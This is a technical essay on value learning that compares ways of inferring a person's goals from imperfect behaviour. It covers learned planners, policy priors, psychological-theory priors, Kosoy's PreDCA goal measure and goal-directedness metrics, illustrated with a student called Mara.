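A designer who allows only models made up of a planner and a reward will always get a planner and a reward, whether or not they correspond to anything in the person. The question of whether they do came up in the comments under a post by Kaj_Sotala (2015), in *Concept Safety*, on whether AI systems might come to use the same concepts as people.

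The commenter jacob_cannell proposed fitting a large model of human behaviour that includes a utility function, and then giving that function to a more capable agent. He thought a few hundred lines of code could specify the necessary structure, given unlimited data and computing power. Paul Christiano replied that he couldn't tell whether the plan was to extract structure that the brain already has or to create new structure by finding a simple model "much more modular than the brain itself". He thought both would be hard.

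He wrote that he would be very surprised if a separate part of the brain implemented a person's utility function. If none does, he expected the brain's complexity to end up in the account of her errors, which has to specify which considerations she won't have time to think about. The part of the model labelled "utility" might then hold only a rule of thumb that explains a small share of what she does. In a flexible enough framework, that part could even use a full model of the person and reward whatever that model predicts, which would be equivalent to the greedy pair.

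Cannell answered that the most successful overall theory of the brain describes it as a reinforcement learning agent, and that good data matter more than the prior. He suggested an experiment in which a system infers the score of an Atari game from expert play and then tries to beat the experts. Christiano agreed that this would probably work better than imitation. He doubted that it would lead to perfect play, because he expected most existing methods to converge on whatever the expert does most often if they had enough data and a rich enough description of each situation.

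Cannell then wrote out the equations for a simple agent and conceded part of the point. The agent's rewards and its beliefs about the world could substitute for each other, so the learner needed more structure than he had thought. He proposed training the world model first, on situations without actions, and limiting it to the size of the human cortex. Neither of them tested any of this.

A short list of planners prevents the outcome Christiano described, since none of them can contain a full model of the person. But choosing the list means deciding in advance how to divide a person into a goal and mistakes. The experiments with human judges show that people describe each other in terms of goals and temptations, but people would do this whether or not the brain stores a goal separately, so the experiments don't settle whether the division is real. A reward inferred from one type of behaviour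 would be better evidence if it also predicted quite different behaviour. For a narrow task such as landing a spacecraft, whether the division is real may not matter, because the imposed goal only has to be good enough to help.

### Signs of failure

A designer can refit the model with a slightly different planner and check whether the inferred goal stays the same. In Alice's case, adding one well-known bias to the list removed the learner's certainty. If a small change in the assumed discount factor also reverses the inferred preference, and confidence is high in each version, then the confidence comes from the planner. Agreement among several planners is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may all leave out the same mistake. For example, none of the planners in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* is subject to anchoring.

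A high noise estimate can also suggest that the learner's models lack the right planner. When Alice finally wrote her paper, the learner without discounting had to treat her as highly erratic, though her behaviour followed a simple pattern. Errors that cluster suggest the same problem. If Mara's four lapses were random, the chance that they would fall on exactly the four evenings when her phone was near would be 1 in 4,845.

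These checks work only if the model fits the data imperfectly. With an unrestricted reward, a Boltzmann planner can match Mara's behaviour on all 20 evenings, including her lapses, which leaves no errors to examine. The designer then has to test the model on whole situations left out of the training data, rather than on individual choices. For example, a learner that infers Mara likes videos when her phone is near will predict that she keeps the phone on her desk during exam week. If she gives it to a friend, the learner's model of her has the wrong goal or the wrong planner.

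## Starting from near-rational choice and letting data correct it

Any fixed list of planners leaves out the mistakes its author didn't think of. A more flexible approach keeps the goal component but has the learner fit the planner to data, starting with one that chooses well. For Mara, the learner would begin with a planner that does whatever serves her goal. The learner's forecasts would fail when her phone is near, and it would adjust the planner until they improved, without anyone having to write a rule about phones.

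But the same lapses could change the inferred reward instead, and a flexible enough planner could learn Mara's whole timetable and stop using the reward.

### A planner made from a neural network

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) built such a learner and tested it on simulated people. Its planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. The network's layers are modelled on value iteration, a standard algorithm that finds optimal policies by repeatedly updating the value of each place from the values of its neighbours. The update rule is adjustable, so the same network can become a good planner or a biased one.

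Gradient descent can train the model's planner while the rewards stay fixed, its rewards while the planner stays fixed, or both together. It changes their numbers step by step to reduce the error, which is the mismatch between the predicted policy and the observed one.

The simulated people moved around random 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried a positive or negative reward. Of the six people, one planned optimally and two discounted hyperbolically, like the Naive and Sophisticated walkers near the donut shop. A myopic one planned only a few steps ahead, an overconfident one underestimated the risk of slipping sideways, and an underconfident one overestimated it. Each also had a noisy version that chose actions with Boltzmann probabilities.

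Shah and colleagues trained the planner in two ways. In the first, they fitted it to 7,000 policies and the rewards behind them, then froze it and inferred the rewards behind 1,000 more policies. In the second, they provided no rewards. They trained the planner to copy a simulated optimal agent, used it to make initial estimates of the rewards behind 8,000 policies, and then adjusted the planner and the estimates together.

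To score an inferred reward, they computed the optimal plan for it and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward that plan earned. They also tested how often each model predicted the person's moves after the walls had changed. The table averages their published results separately over the six noiseless people and the six noisy ones, and averages the prediction results over all twelve.

| Learner | Reward earned, noiseless | Reward earned, noisy | Moves predicted |
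|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes an optimal person | 87% | 47% | 59% |
| Network, assumes a Boltzmann person | 75% | 85% | 59% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 60% |
| Network, learned from an optimal start | 87% | 86% | 61% |
| Network, learned with no optimal start | 3% | 3% | 69% |
| Exact planner, assumes a near-optimal person | 96% | 48% | 24% |

Learning the planner gave the best results overall. The version that started from an optimal planner did as well as assuming optimality on noiseless people, and about as well as assuming Boltzmann noise on noisy people, so the gain came mostly from distinguishing the two groups. The clearest sign of a learned bias comes from the version with known rewards. For the noisy hyperbolic discounters, it obtained almost 99 percent of the possible reward, compared with about 76 percent for the Boltzmann assumption.

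The network was also an imperfect planner. Replacing it with exact value iteration raised the score from 87 to 96 percent for noiseless people, and Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from imperfect planning is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. The results for noisy people complicate that conclusion, because the exact planner did badly on them and earned less overall than either learned planner. An exact planner fitted to the noise would have been a harder test.

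The fifth row matters most for value learning because that model predicted moves better than any other, yet its reward was the worst and nearly worthless. The exact planner predicted only a quarter of the moves, partly because many squares have several equally good moves, but for noiseless people it found almost all the reward.

### Which assumption does the work

Both versions assume that a person plans the same way in similar situations, so a single network must work for every grid. The fifth row also includes this assumption, which shows that the assumption isn't enough on its own. It doesn't favour a planner that maximises the right reward over one that minimises the negative of that reward.

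In the first version, the learner can use known rewards to rule out a planner that minimises reward, because it sees a person walk toward squares it knows to be good. In the second version, it has to rely on the optimal start to do this. Rohin Shah told the podcast host Daniel Filan that he had expected known rewards to help considerably more than the optimal start, and was surprised that the average difference was small. The paper's explanation is that most of the simulated people were close to optimal, and the planner trained on known rewards did not begin from that assumption.

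Starting the network as a rational planner works as a prior because gradient descent usually changes the network only as much as it needs to reduce the error. Many planners fit Mara's evenings, and gradient descent tends to reach one near the rational planner. But Filan pointed out that the strength of this prior depends on the number and size of the training steps. He suggested penalising the distance between the network's current and starting weights, so that the designer can set the strength directly. Shah agreed that this seemed better. He had used initialisation because it was the first approach he thought of, and it worked reasonably well.

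Filan described how experimenters can come close to knowing a real person's rewards by paying her in lottery tickets. If she prefers winning the prize to not winning it, then under expected utility theory, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much to her as one, whatever the prize is worth. An experimenter could use tasks paid this way to learn how Mara plans and then apply the result to her evenings. This works only if she makes the same mistakes with lottery tickets as with her phone, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

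### A prior over whole policies

In the Boltzmann model, each choice is a fresh draw. Suppose a person's shortest way to work is route B, and for four days she takes route A. If the learner knows that she only wants to get to work quickly, a Boltzmann planner will predict route B on the fifth day as confidently as on the first. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, use this example to argue for a prior over whole policies. They set

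P(π) ∝ exp(α *J*(π)),

where *J*(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect to earn. Better policies are still exponentially more probable, but the person now draws one policy and keeps to it. Each observed choice is evidence about which policy she drew, so after four days on route A the model predicts route A.

Suppose the prior for someone who wants to pass assigns 88 percent to a habit of studying when the phone is near and 12 percent to a habit of watching videos, and that people keep to their habits 95 percent of the time. The forecast probability that Mara will watch videos starts at 16 percent, then rises to 70 percent after one evening of videos and 93 percent after two. A Boltzmann planner with the exam reward and an α of 2 predicts 12 percent every time.

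This could also protect the inferred goal. Suppose Mara watches videos on ten evenings of the same kind, all with her phone nearby. Under a Boltzmann planner, each evening multiplies the odds that she likes videos by about 7, so ten evenings multiply them by nearly 500 million. Under the policy prior, the odds change by a factor of about 7 in total, however often she repeats the habit, because only acquiring it was unlikely. A reasonable prior in favour of the exam outweighs that. The protection weakens if the prior treats her four kinds of phone evening as four separate habits, because the factor is then about 7 for each and about 3,000 altogether.

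Computing this distribution is hard because there are so many policies. Laidlaw and Dragan approximate it with a network that takes a situation and a list of random numbers. Each list produces a different policy, and they train the network to earn reward while keeping the policies diverse. They then generate behaviour from 50,000 sampled policies and train a second network to predict each next action from the earlier ones. None of this requires human data if the designer knows the reward.

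Laidlaw and Dragan tested the result on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, Boltzmann rationality predicted players no better than chance. The policy prior did nearly as well as a network trained on recordings of other players, although it had less than three minutes of data on each player. Part of the gap came from players standing still, which they did most of the time. When those moments were excluded, Boltzmann rationality improved but still predicted less accurately than the policy prior.

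They also trained artificial partners for a simulated player copied from human recordings. Partners trained with the policy prior consistently outperformed those trained with Boltzmann rationality. Surprisingly, giving a partner a memory of the player's earlier actions made little difference. The benefit for cooperation may therefore have come mostly from practising with many kinds of player, rather than from adapting to a particular one.

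In all of these tests, the learner was given the reward. Laidlaw and Dragan expect better prediction to improve reward inference too, but leave testing this to future work. The fifth row of Shah's results is a reason for caution. However, the policy prior has an advantage over the model in that row, because it derives its policies from a reward and so can't leave the reward out.

### Starting from a psychological theory

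A learner can also start with a theory of how people actually choose. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues did this for choices between gambles. The theory they used, BEAST, combines a gamble's average payoff with four tendencies, such as expecting the worst outcome or treating all outcomes as equally likely. They generated BEAST's choices for tens of thousands of invented problems and trained a network to reproduce them. Then they fitted the network to human choices in small steps, so that it would keep most of what it had learned.

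On a 2015 prediction contest with only 90 problems, a similar network trained directly on the human data had a mean squared error of 0.0739. BEAST alone had 0.0099, the winning entry 0.0088 and the pretrained network 0.0053. Ninety problems were too few to train a network from scratch, but enough to improve one that had already learned BEAST's predictions.

Bourgin and colleagues also collected more than 240,000 choices on some 13,000 problems and varied how much of this data they trained the network on. With 1 percent of the training data, the error was 0.016 when the network started from the theory and 0.039 when it didn't. With a quarter of the data, the advantage shrank to 0.0009. With all of it, the errors were 0.00945 and 0.00947, so starting from the theory had almost no effect on the accuracy of the forecasts.

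A prior used for prediction should give way to data. This is riskier for a value learner that relies on its prior to protect the goal, because data can weaken any part of the prior that makes predictions worse. Data do not weaken the preference for the exam pair over the reversed exam pair, since both make the same predictions, but they do count against a goal-shaped model whenever a planner that relies less on the reward would predict better.

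Pretraining on a theory doesn't give the network a goal component either. BEAST calculates a value for each gamble, but the network learns to reproduce only the choices BEAST predicts, so it need not store a value anywhere a designer could find it.

### What each constraint costs in accuracy

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues measured how much accuracy a designer loses by insisting on a particular structure. Using almost 10,000 gambling problems, they trained a series of networks, each with fewer restrictions than a classic theory. The scores below are the share of problems for which a model predicted the option most people chose.

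| What the model allows | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Any utility for each payoff, weighted by its true probability | 81.41% |
| Any utility, and any distortion of the probabilities | 82.33% |
| A mixture of two utility functions and two distortions, chosen to suit the problem | 84.15% |
| Any function of the two gambles | 84.81% |

The first model has an obvious goal component, a single curve that gives the value of each sum of money. The last model has no such component but predicts 3.4 points better. The mixture model closes about four fifths of that gap with parts that people can interpret. It combines a utility function that weights losses more heavily than equal gains with one that treats them alike, and a small network sets the weight on each function based on the payoffs offered.

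So a model can keep a readable structure without losing much accuracy. But a goal described by the mixture is harder to use than one described by a single curve. If Mara values the same loss differently depending on whether the alternative is safe or risky, an assistant has to decide which valuation is her preference and which is a distortion, or accept that her preference depends on the alternative. The data favoured models in which the value of one gamble depends on the other, but they don't show which interpretation is right.

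The amount of data mattered here too, since theories written by people beat the trained networks when data were about as plentiful as in earlier experiments but lost when there were more. Peterson and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data may have kept psychological theories simple. The successor study, *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025), found a similar advantage in two-player games, where a network trained on more than 90,000 decisions predicted people's choices better than leading theories did.

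### Later versions of a planner that bends

Recent work has mostly made the planner flexible in limited ways. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets α vary with the situation, so a person can be careful in one place and careless in another. If α can't go below zero, the worst this planner can represent is a coin flip. Setting α to zero when Mara's phone is near would cut the advantage of the reward under which she prefers videos from about 3,000 to about 10. That is a large improvement, but a preference still explains four lapses out of four slightly better than four coin flips do.

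*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) models a demonstrator as making separate Boltzmann errors in choosing a strategy and in carrying it out. Mara could then be good at planning her revision but bad at sitting down to do it. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) gives a robot a set of realistic policies for each candidate goal. This resembles the policy prior, but it requires someone to list the goals and the person to keep the same goal throughout the task.

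We can also limit how far from optimal the person may be without describing her errors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does this and keeps every reward consistent with the limits. With rewards of 0 or 1 per evening, Mara falls 4 points short of the best possible total under the exam reward and 16 points short under its reverse. A limit of 5 points therefore excludes the reverse, but not the empty or greedy pair, under which she makes no mistakes. Something else has to rule those out.

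Most of these methods also treat a person's way of choosing as fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) criticizes earlier work, including Laidlaw and Dragan's, for this and studies people who are still learning. If Mara starts leaving her phone in another room halfway through the term, a method that assumes a fixed planner has to average over her two habits or infer that her goal has changed.

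*AssistanceZero* (2025) suggests that a rational model of the person may not be the best starting point for an assistant. The paper trained assistants to help build structures from blocks, using eight different models of the person, and then tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with rational or Boltzmann-rational models did worst. Those trained with piKL, which plans toward the goal but penalises departures from a policy copied from people, did best. piKL starts with imitation and adjusts it toward the goal, the reverse of Shah's procedure.

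### How the planner can take over

Suppose a designer models Mara's planner as a large network that starts out rational and is penalized for moving away from that start. With enough data, the penalty becomes negligible, just as the extra length of a whole-person simulation did. If the network can predict her better by learning her routines directly, it eventually will, and the exam reward may no longer affect its predictions.

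A planner with only a few adjustable numbers lacks the capacity to store a person's routines, however much data it gets. This limit may matter little for familiar tasks. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), which examines whether models like Centaur need 70 billion parameters, found that size is not what limits prediction on the kinds of task a model was trained on. Size matters more when a model has to generalize to new tasks.

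The reward also needs a limit. Laidlaw and Dragan warn that a high-capacity reward makes the method equivalent to imitation. Starting from a rational planner makes this more likely, because the greedy pair fits Mara perfectly without any change to the planner. In Shah's grids, the reward could depend on the person's position but not on her direction of movement, so it could not simply reward each observed move.

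Varied tasks help keep the planner relying on the reward. If a person heads for the top corner in one grid and the bottom corner in another, a single planner needs the reward to predict where she will go. If every observation of Mara comes from one term with one exam, her reward never changes, and the planner can learn to predict studying without it. Adding data from a course she is taking only out of interest would force the planner to use the difference in what she wants.

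Sharing a reward across tasks guards against the opposite fault, in which the reward treats her mistakes as preferences. If the same reward has to explain her evenings at home, in the library and at a friend's flat, adding a taste for videos just to explain the evenings at home will make its predictions for the other places worse. This works only if the planner is too limited to treat each place as a special case. Shah conceded to Filan that he couldn't formally define planning "the same way" in different environments, because a single planner can always contain a separate rule for each one. In practice, he relied on the tendency of neural networks to find simple solutions.

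### Watching for a reward that has stopped working

The simplest check is to change the inferred reward and see whether the forecasts change. A designer can do this throughout training, for instance by replacing the exam reward with zero every thousand steps and recording how much the loss rises. If the rise shrinks while the forecasts keep improving, the planner is learning to predict behavior with less dependence on the reward.

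This check could miss a failure like the one in Shah's model without an optimal start. The model's inferred reward earned 2.6 percent for all twelve simulated people, with the same margin of error. A reward that reflected what each person wanted would be unlikely to score the same for an optimal person and a myopic one. Yet the model still predicted moves accurately after the walls had changed, which seems to require some information about where the person was heading. The planner may have ignored the reward, or the reward may have encoded that information in a form that only this planner could use. In the second case, changing the reward would change the forecasts, so the check would not detect the problem.

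Giving the inferred reward to an ordinary planner shows whether it is only a code that the learned planner can read. If Mara's inferred reward represents a wish to pass, a rational planner that maximises it should have her study. Shah and colleagues used this test to score their rewards. It requires either a few tasks with known rewards or someone who can recognise a sensible plan. Training again from a different random start can also expose a reward that the learned planner ignores, because that reward will probably come out differently.

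A designer can also train the same system on an artificial person whose goal is known. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) includes a control experiment of this kind, which replaced human choices with those of a program that maximises expected value. Calculating expected value then became the main mechanism in the language model's explanations. A value learner's inferred reward should similarly change when the designer swaps Mara's evenings for those of a simulated student who wants to fail. If it stays the same, the reward does not depend on what the student wants.

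## Weighting hypotheses by how well they describe an agent

Another kind of prior doesn't fit a planner, so it avoids the risk that a flexible planner will stop using the reward. The less likely Mara would be to serve a goal as well by choosing at random, the more weight the prior gives that goal. Someone choosing at random would rarely study on 16 evenings out of 20, so the exam reward gains weight. A goal gains no weight if almost any behaviour would serve it equally well.

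### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, proposed a prior of this kind in 2022. It is part of PreDCA, her plan for an AI system that identifies its user and infers what the user wants. If *U* is a candidate reward function and π\* is the person's actual policy, the weight of *U* is

P(*U*) ∝ 2^(−*K*(*U*)) / Pr[*U*(π) ≥ *U*(π\*)], with π drawn from ξ.

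Here *U*(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect to earn under *U*, and *K*(*U*) is the description length of *U* in bits. The baseline ξ is a probability distribution over policies. The denominator is therefore the chance that a policy drawn at random from ξ does at least as well by *U* as the person does. In bits, the score of a goal is

*g* − *K*(*U*), where *g* = −log₂ Pr[*U*(π) ≥ *U*(π\*)].

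A goal's score rises by one bit each time the share of random policies that achieve it as well as the person does halves, and falls by one bit for each bit of the goal's description.

Kosoy and Appel introduced the quantity *g* in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* to define the intelligence of a program. They write it with a loss function, where smaller is better, so their inequality is reversed but equivalent. Their definition measures how well a program pursues a fixed goal, whereas PreDCA compares goals for a fixed behaviour. Kosoy has called the resulting formula her best guess after thinking about it briefly, and she would trust it more if someone proved that it recovers the goal of a sufficiently effective agent almost unambiguously.

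### Scoring Mara

Suppose the baseline makes all 1,048,576 possible lists of evenings equally likely, and a goal's total reward is the number of evenings that match it. The last two rows below are versions of the reward in the greedy pair, which rewards exactly what Mara does. The table subtracts only the bits needed to list exceptions to "studying is good".

| Goal | Policies that do at least as well | Bits earned | Bits for exceptions | Score |
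|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying | 6,196 | 7.4 | 0 | 7.4 |
| Nothing (zero reward) | 1,048,576 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Videos (the reversed goal) | 1,047,225 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Exactly what she does, as studying with four arbitrary exceptions | 1 | 20 | at least 12.2 | at most 7.8 |
| Exactly what she does, as studying except when the phone is near | 1 | 20 | 5 | 15 |

The empty goal scores zero because every policy satisfies it equally, and the reversed goal scores close to zero because nearly every random policy includes at least four evenings of videos. Simplicity alone could not distinguish the exam reward from these two goals.

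The exam reward's lead over the empty goal is small, though. Stating that studying is good also takes some bits, and if it takes more than 7.4, the empty goal scores higher. More evidence widens the lead enough to fix this. With 200 kinds of evening and the same rate of lapses, the exam reward scores about 59 bits.

The exam reward and the goal with four arbitrary exceptions nearly tie because their weights depend on similar counts of policies. There are 4,845 ways to place four lapses among 20 evenings, so specifying the right one takes 12.2 bits. Those 4,845 policies make up most of the 6,196 that do at least as well as Mara at studying. If the description also has to state the number of exceptions, which takes about 4.4 bits when any number from 0 to 20 is equally likely, the exam reward is favored by a factor of about 16. The prior therefore handles scattered mistakes reasonably well.

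This prior fails when the mistakes follow a rule. If "phone near" takes 5 bits to describe, the wrong goal beats the exam reward by a factor of almost 200. More evidence makes this worse. With 200 kinds of evening, the phone rule still takes 5 bits, but the wrong goal scores 195 and the exam reward scores 59. An assistant using this prior would very confidently conclude that Mara wants videos whenever her phone is near.

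### Choosing the random policies

Under a uniform baseline, an exact match with someone's behaviour scores one bit for every two-way choice, however simple the behaviour is. Over a long enough life, the total would exceed the description length of the person's brain, and the best-scoring goal would be to do exactly what that brain does. Kosoy and Appel suggest a baseline that favours simple policies instead, which largely removes the problem.

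Suppose "study every evening" takes 3 bits to describe and the phone rule takes 5 more. Mara's policy then has a probability of about 1 in 2⁸ under the simplicity baseline. The goal of doing exactly what she does gains about 8 bits but also takes about 8 bits to describe, so its score is close to zero.

Unfortunately, the exam reward's score also falls to about zero. Studying every evening is a simple policy that does better than Mara, so about one random policy in eight beats her. The exam reward gains 3 bits but takes about 3 bits to state, so it scores about the same as the phone goal and the empty goal. Only the reversed goal scores clearly lower.

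The exam reward can beat the empty goal when the know-how needed to pass takes many more bits to describe than the goal itself. If the shortest policy that does as well as Mara takes 1,000 bits to describe and "she wants to pass" takes 50, her goal scores the difference, 950. But if the phone exception adds 5 bits to both the policy and the goal, "she wants to pass, except when her phone is near" also scores 950. So the better baseline removes the wrong goal's advantage without giving the right goal one.

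### Agents and devices

A learner might also decide whether to look for a goal at all. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A device is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, while an agent is something that optimises a function in an environment. They begin with even odds and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = *M*ₐ / (*M*ₐ + *M*_d),

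where *M*ₐ is the average probability that the agent explanations give the behaviour and *M*_d is the average for the device explanations, each weighted by its prior.

A falling stone is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a wish to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally short. The network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but a mechanical description of it would have to list a vast number of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

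Orseau and his co-authors tested the idea on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. The device explanations were based only on the triangle's last move and what was in front of it. In the agent explanations, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons and made mistakes at some unknown rate. The table gives each explanation's log loss in natural logarithms, so a difference of 7 means odds of about 1,100 to 1.

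| Path | Loss as a device | Loss as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heading for one balloon, then another, if the goal can't change | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| The same path, if the goal can change | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

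The agent explanation still holds when the route to the balloon is very inefficient, because few simple reactions would lead there at all. But the path toward two balloons looks mechanical unless the list of agents includes one that can change its mind. As with Alice's procrastination, the conclusion depends on which kinds of imperfect agent the designer thought of.

The same formulas favour a device when applied to Mara's 20 evenings. A device that learns separate habits for evenings with and without the phone gives her record a probability of 1 in 85. An agent that wants to study, with an unknown error rate, gives it about 1 in 102,000. An agent that wants videos gives it exactly the same probability, because Orseau and his co-authors treat every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and someone who wants videos but errs 80 percent of the time behaves just like Mara. Her record is therefore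 about 1,200 times as probable under the device as under either agent, so a learner that relied on this comparison would model Mara as a set of habits and stop looking for a goal.

The goal does badly here because it implies the same action every evening, so it predicts no more than a habit would. In the grid, a single balloon explains a left turn in one place and a right turn in another. Mara's goal would likewise do better with evidence from varied situations.

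A strict simplicity prior limits how decisive this comparison can be. The set of all computable devices includes a program that takes a goal and works out how to pursue it, so the shortest device description can exceed the agent description by at most the length of that program. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing devices for computing time, which weakens this limit. But their framework doesn't penalize agents for the time spent planning, so nearly everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty for the description length of goals. They leave open how well the resulting probabilities would match human judgements.

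### Measuring goal-directedness

*Agents and Devices* compares a goal with a mechanism. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare it with chance, as Kosoy does, but they use predictive accuracy where she counts policies. For a known reward function, they consider people at every level of competence. At each level, they assume that behaviour is otherwise as random as possible, which in the usual setting gives the soft-optimal planner with a different value of α. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

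MEG(π) = max over α of E[ Σ (log π_α(*a* | *s*) − log(1/|*A*|)) ].

The sum runs over the person's decisions. π_α(*a* | *s*) is the probability the planner assigns to her action, and 1/|*A*| is the probability of picking it by a blind guess among |*A*| actions. MEG measures how much the best version of "she is pursuing this goal" improves the forecast over blind guessing.

In one example, a mouse moves toward a piece of cheese 80 percent of the time. Predicting its moves from the goal of getting the cheese gives an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69. Multiplying the reward by a constant doesn't change the score, and a goal that the decisions can't affect always scores zero.

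Mara studies 80 percent of the time, so she also scores 0.19 an evening, or about 5.6 bits over all 20 evenings. She gets the same score for wanting videos, because α can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note this and accept it, since consistently failing at something is as unlikely to be an accident as consistently succeeding. They add that anyone who disagrees can give a negative score to behaviour that does worse than chance, which would rule out Mara's reversed goal. Kosoy's measure doesn't need this correction because it counts only the policies that do at least as well as the agent's.

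The experiments used a windy four-by-ten grid in which an agent must reach a goal square while avoiding a cliff. Making an optimal policy increasingly random lowered its score toward zero, whether the score used the true reward or the best-fitting reward found by search. Widening the goal region from one square to four made the task easier and lowered the score for the true reward, because more policies now did well under it. The score for the best-fitting reward stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a reward for reaching only those squares predicted its path better than the true reward did.

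That result resembles the scoring of Mara. The true reward treated all the goal squares alike, but the measure gave more credit to a goal that matched the agent's habits. At the extreme, every deterministic policy gets the highest score for a reward that favors exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the reward depend only on chosen outcomes, not on actions. They mention penalizing complicated rewards, as Kosoy's formula does, as an alternative.

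A designer could allow only rewards that depend on Mara's exam result. This rules out a taste for videos when the phone is near as a goal, but it also assumes in advance that the exam is what matters. If Mara also cares about her friends, the measure can't detect it. Similarly, a person may get a low score only because nobody measured the outcome they care about.

### How PreDCA finds its user

All these calculations assume that someone has told the learner which behaviour is Mara's. A learner that has to decide this for itself might treat Mara and her video app as a single agent. PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) has a way to decide whose goal to serve.

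It relies on a theory called infra-Bayesianism. In episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022), Kosoy described the theory's purpose as analysing learning algorithms when the learner's hypotheses may not include the true environment, a problem known as misspecification. Kosoy and Appel extend the theory with an operation called the bridge transform, which takes a belief about physics and computation and determines which programs the universe is running. Roughly, a program is running if the world would look different had its output been different. For example, if Mara's decision procedure had returned "videos" on a study evening, her desk lamp would have been off.

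The AI system looks among these programs for precursors, which are agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. The person who switched it on is a precursor. A cat that could have chewed through the power cable, or a distant civilisation that could have invaded Earth, might also be one. Many different programs could produce a given precursor's behaviour, so the system picks the program and goal with the highest *g* − *K*(*U*).

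The system then narrows the list to its user. The user should be causally close to the system's start, as someone at the keyboard is, and should have a value of *g* in the range expected of a human. A rough model of human psychology could help exclude the other candidates. If several users remain, the system combines their goals. It pursues the goals users had before it existed, which removes any incentive to change their minds.

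The restriction on *g* could help in Mara's case in another way. The phone goal makes her a perfect optimiser and the exam reward makes her a fairly good one, so a designer who expects people to be imperfect could prefer the exam reward. But the designer would have to decide beforehand how often people fail to do what they want. A student who really does enjoy videos on those evenings would look just as perfect under the phone goal, and the designer could wrongly reject it.

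Soto (2022), in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, raises the same concern about people in general, doubting that even a very capable framework could separate their values from biases so numerous and systematic. He also questions the test for running programs. Suppose one program searches for a proof that a set of axioms is consistent and another searches for a contradiction in them. If one succeeds, the other can't, so changing the output of a program that isn't running could still change the world. The test therefore finds the programs whose outputs the universe contains information about, a larger set than the programs that are running.

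Choosing the user may also be difficult. A system with a simplicity prior has to consider that it might be inside a simulation, and a hypothetical simulator with its own aims could then appear as a precursor. The range on *g* should exclude a superintelligent simulator. But Soto expects that excluding every impostor would require a very precise model of human psychology, because the system searches so many hypotheses that some impostors will be very close to human.

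Kosoy considered another problem the strongest objection to the underlying theory. The theory's mathematics requires that running more computations never makes the world worse, so destroying the universe is always the worst outcome and no additional world can be bad on balance. A commenter asked how the framework could model humans, who can easily imagine fates worse than death. Kosoy answered that she didn't know, and that each solution she had thought of required accepting some strange philosophical claim.

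### Searching a world model for a goal

PreDCA is a theoretical design. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a proposal from a 2022 research training programme, adapts PreDCA's measure to systems built from neural networks. Designers would first train a world model purely to predict observations. A component called the Agentometer would then search this model for policies, and a classifier would pick out those that might belong to the human operator. Another component, the Utiliscope, would use *g* and a simplicity prior to turn these policies into probabilities over the operator's goals. Designers would wait until this point to attach a component that searches for actions serving those goals.

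This would let a designer keep an accurate simulation of Mara and still obtain a goal component. The proposal assumes only that she is good at getting what she wants and that what she wants is fairly simple to describe. It does not require her brain to contain a separate reward function.

Its creators expected the inferred goal to improve along with the world model, even for an operator who is irrational in many ways. They argued that a lower *g* would explain irrational behaviour better than adding odd exceptions to the goal. The scores above support this for scattered lapses but not for Mara's phone, where a single short exception explains all her lapses. The creators anticipated that intelligence and simplicity might need different weights, which a designer could tune on test agents with known goals. On Mara's 20 evenings, the exam reward scores best if each bit of description counts for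 more than about 2.5 bits of *g*. With 200 kinds of evening, that threshold rises to about 28, so a weight tuned on a small example would fail on a larger one.

The proposal also lists difficulties of its own:

- Nobody knows, even in principle, how to identify all the programs running inside a neural network's world model, or how to replace one with another to see what would change. The bridge transform does this only in theory.
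- The Agentometer might find agents with simpler goals and a much higher *g* than any human, such as chess programs or evolution, or agents with harmful aims.
- People might score poorly on the goals they would endorse, in which case the best-scoring goal could recommend things they would reject.
- The world model may use concepts unlike human ones, so the goals that are simplest to state in its terms could be strange ones.
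- Parts of the system could develop aims of their own during training. One member of the team came to see this as the main problem with the approach.

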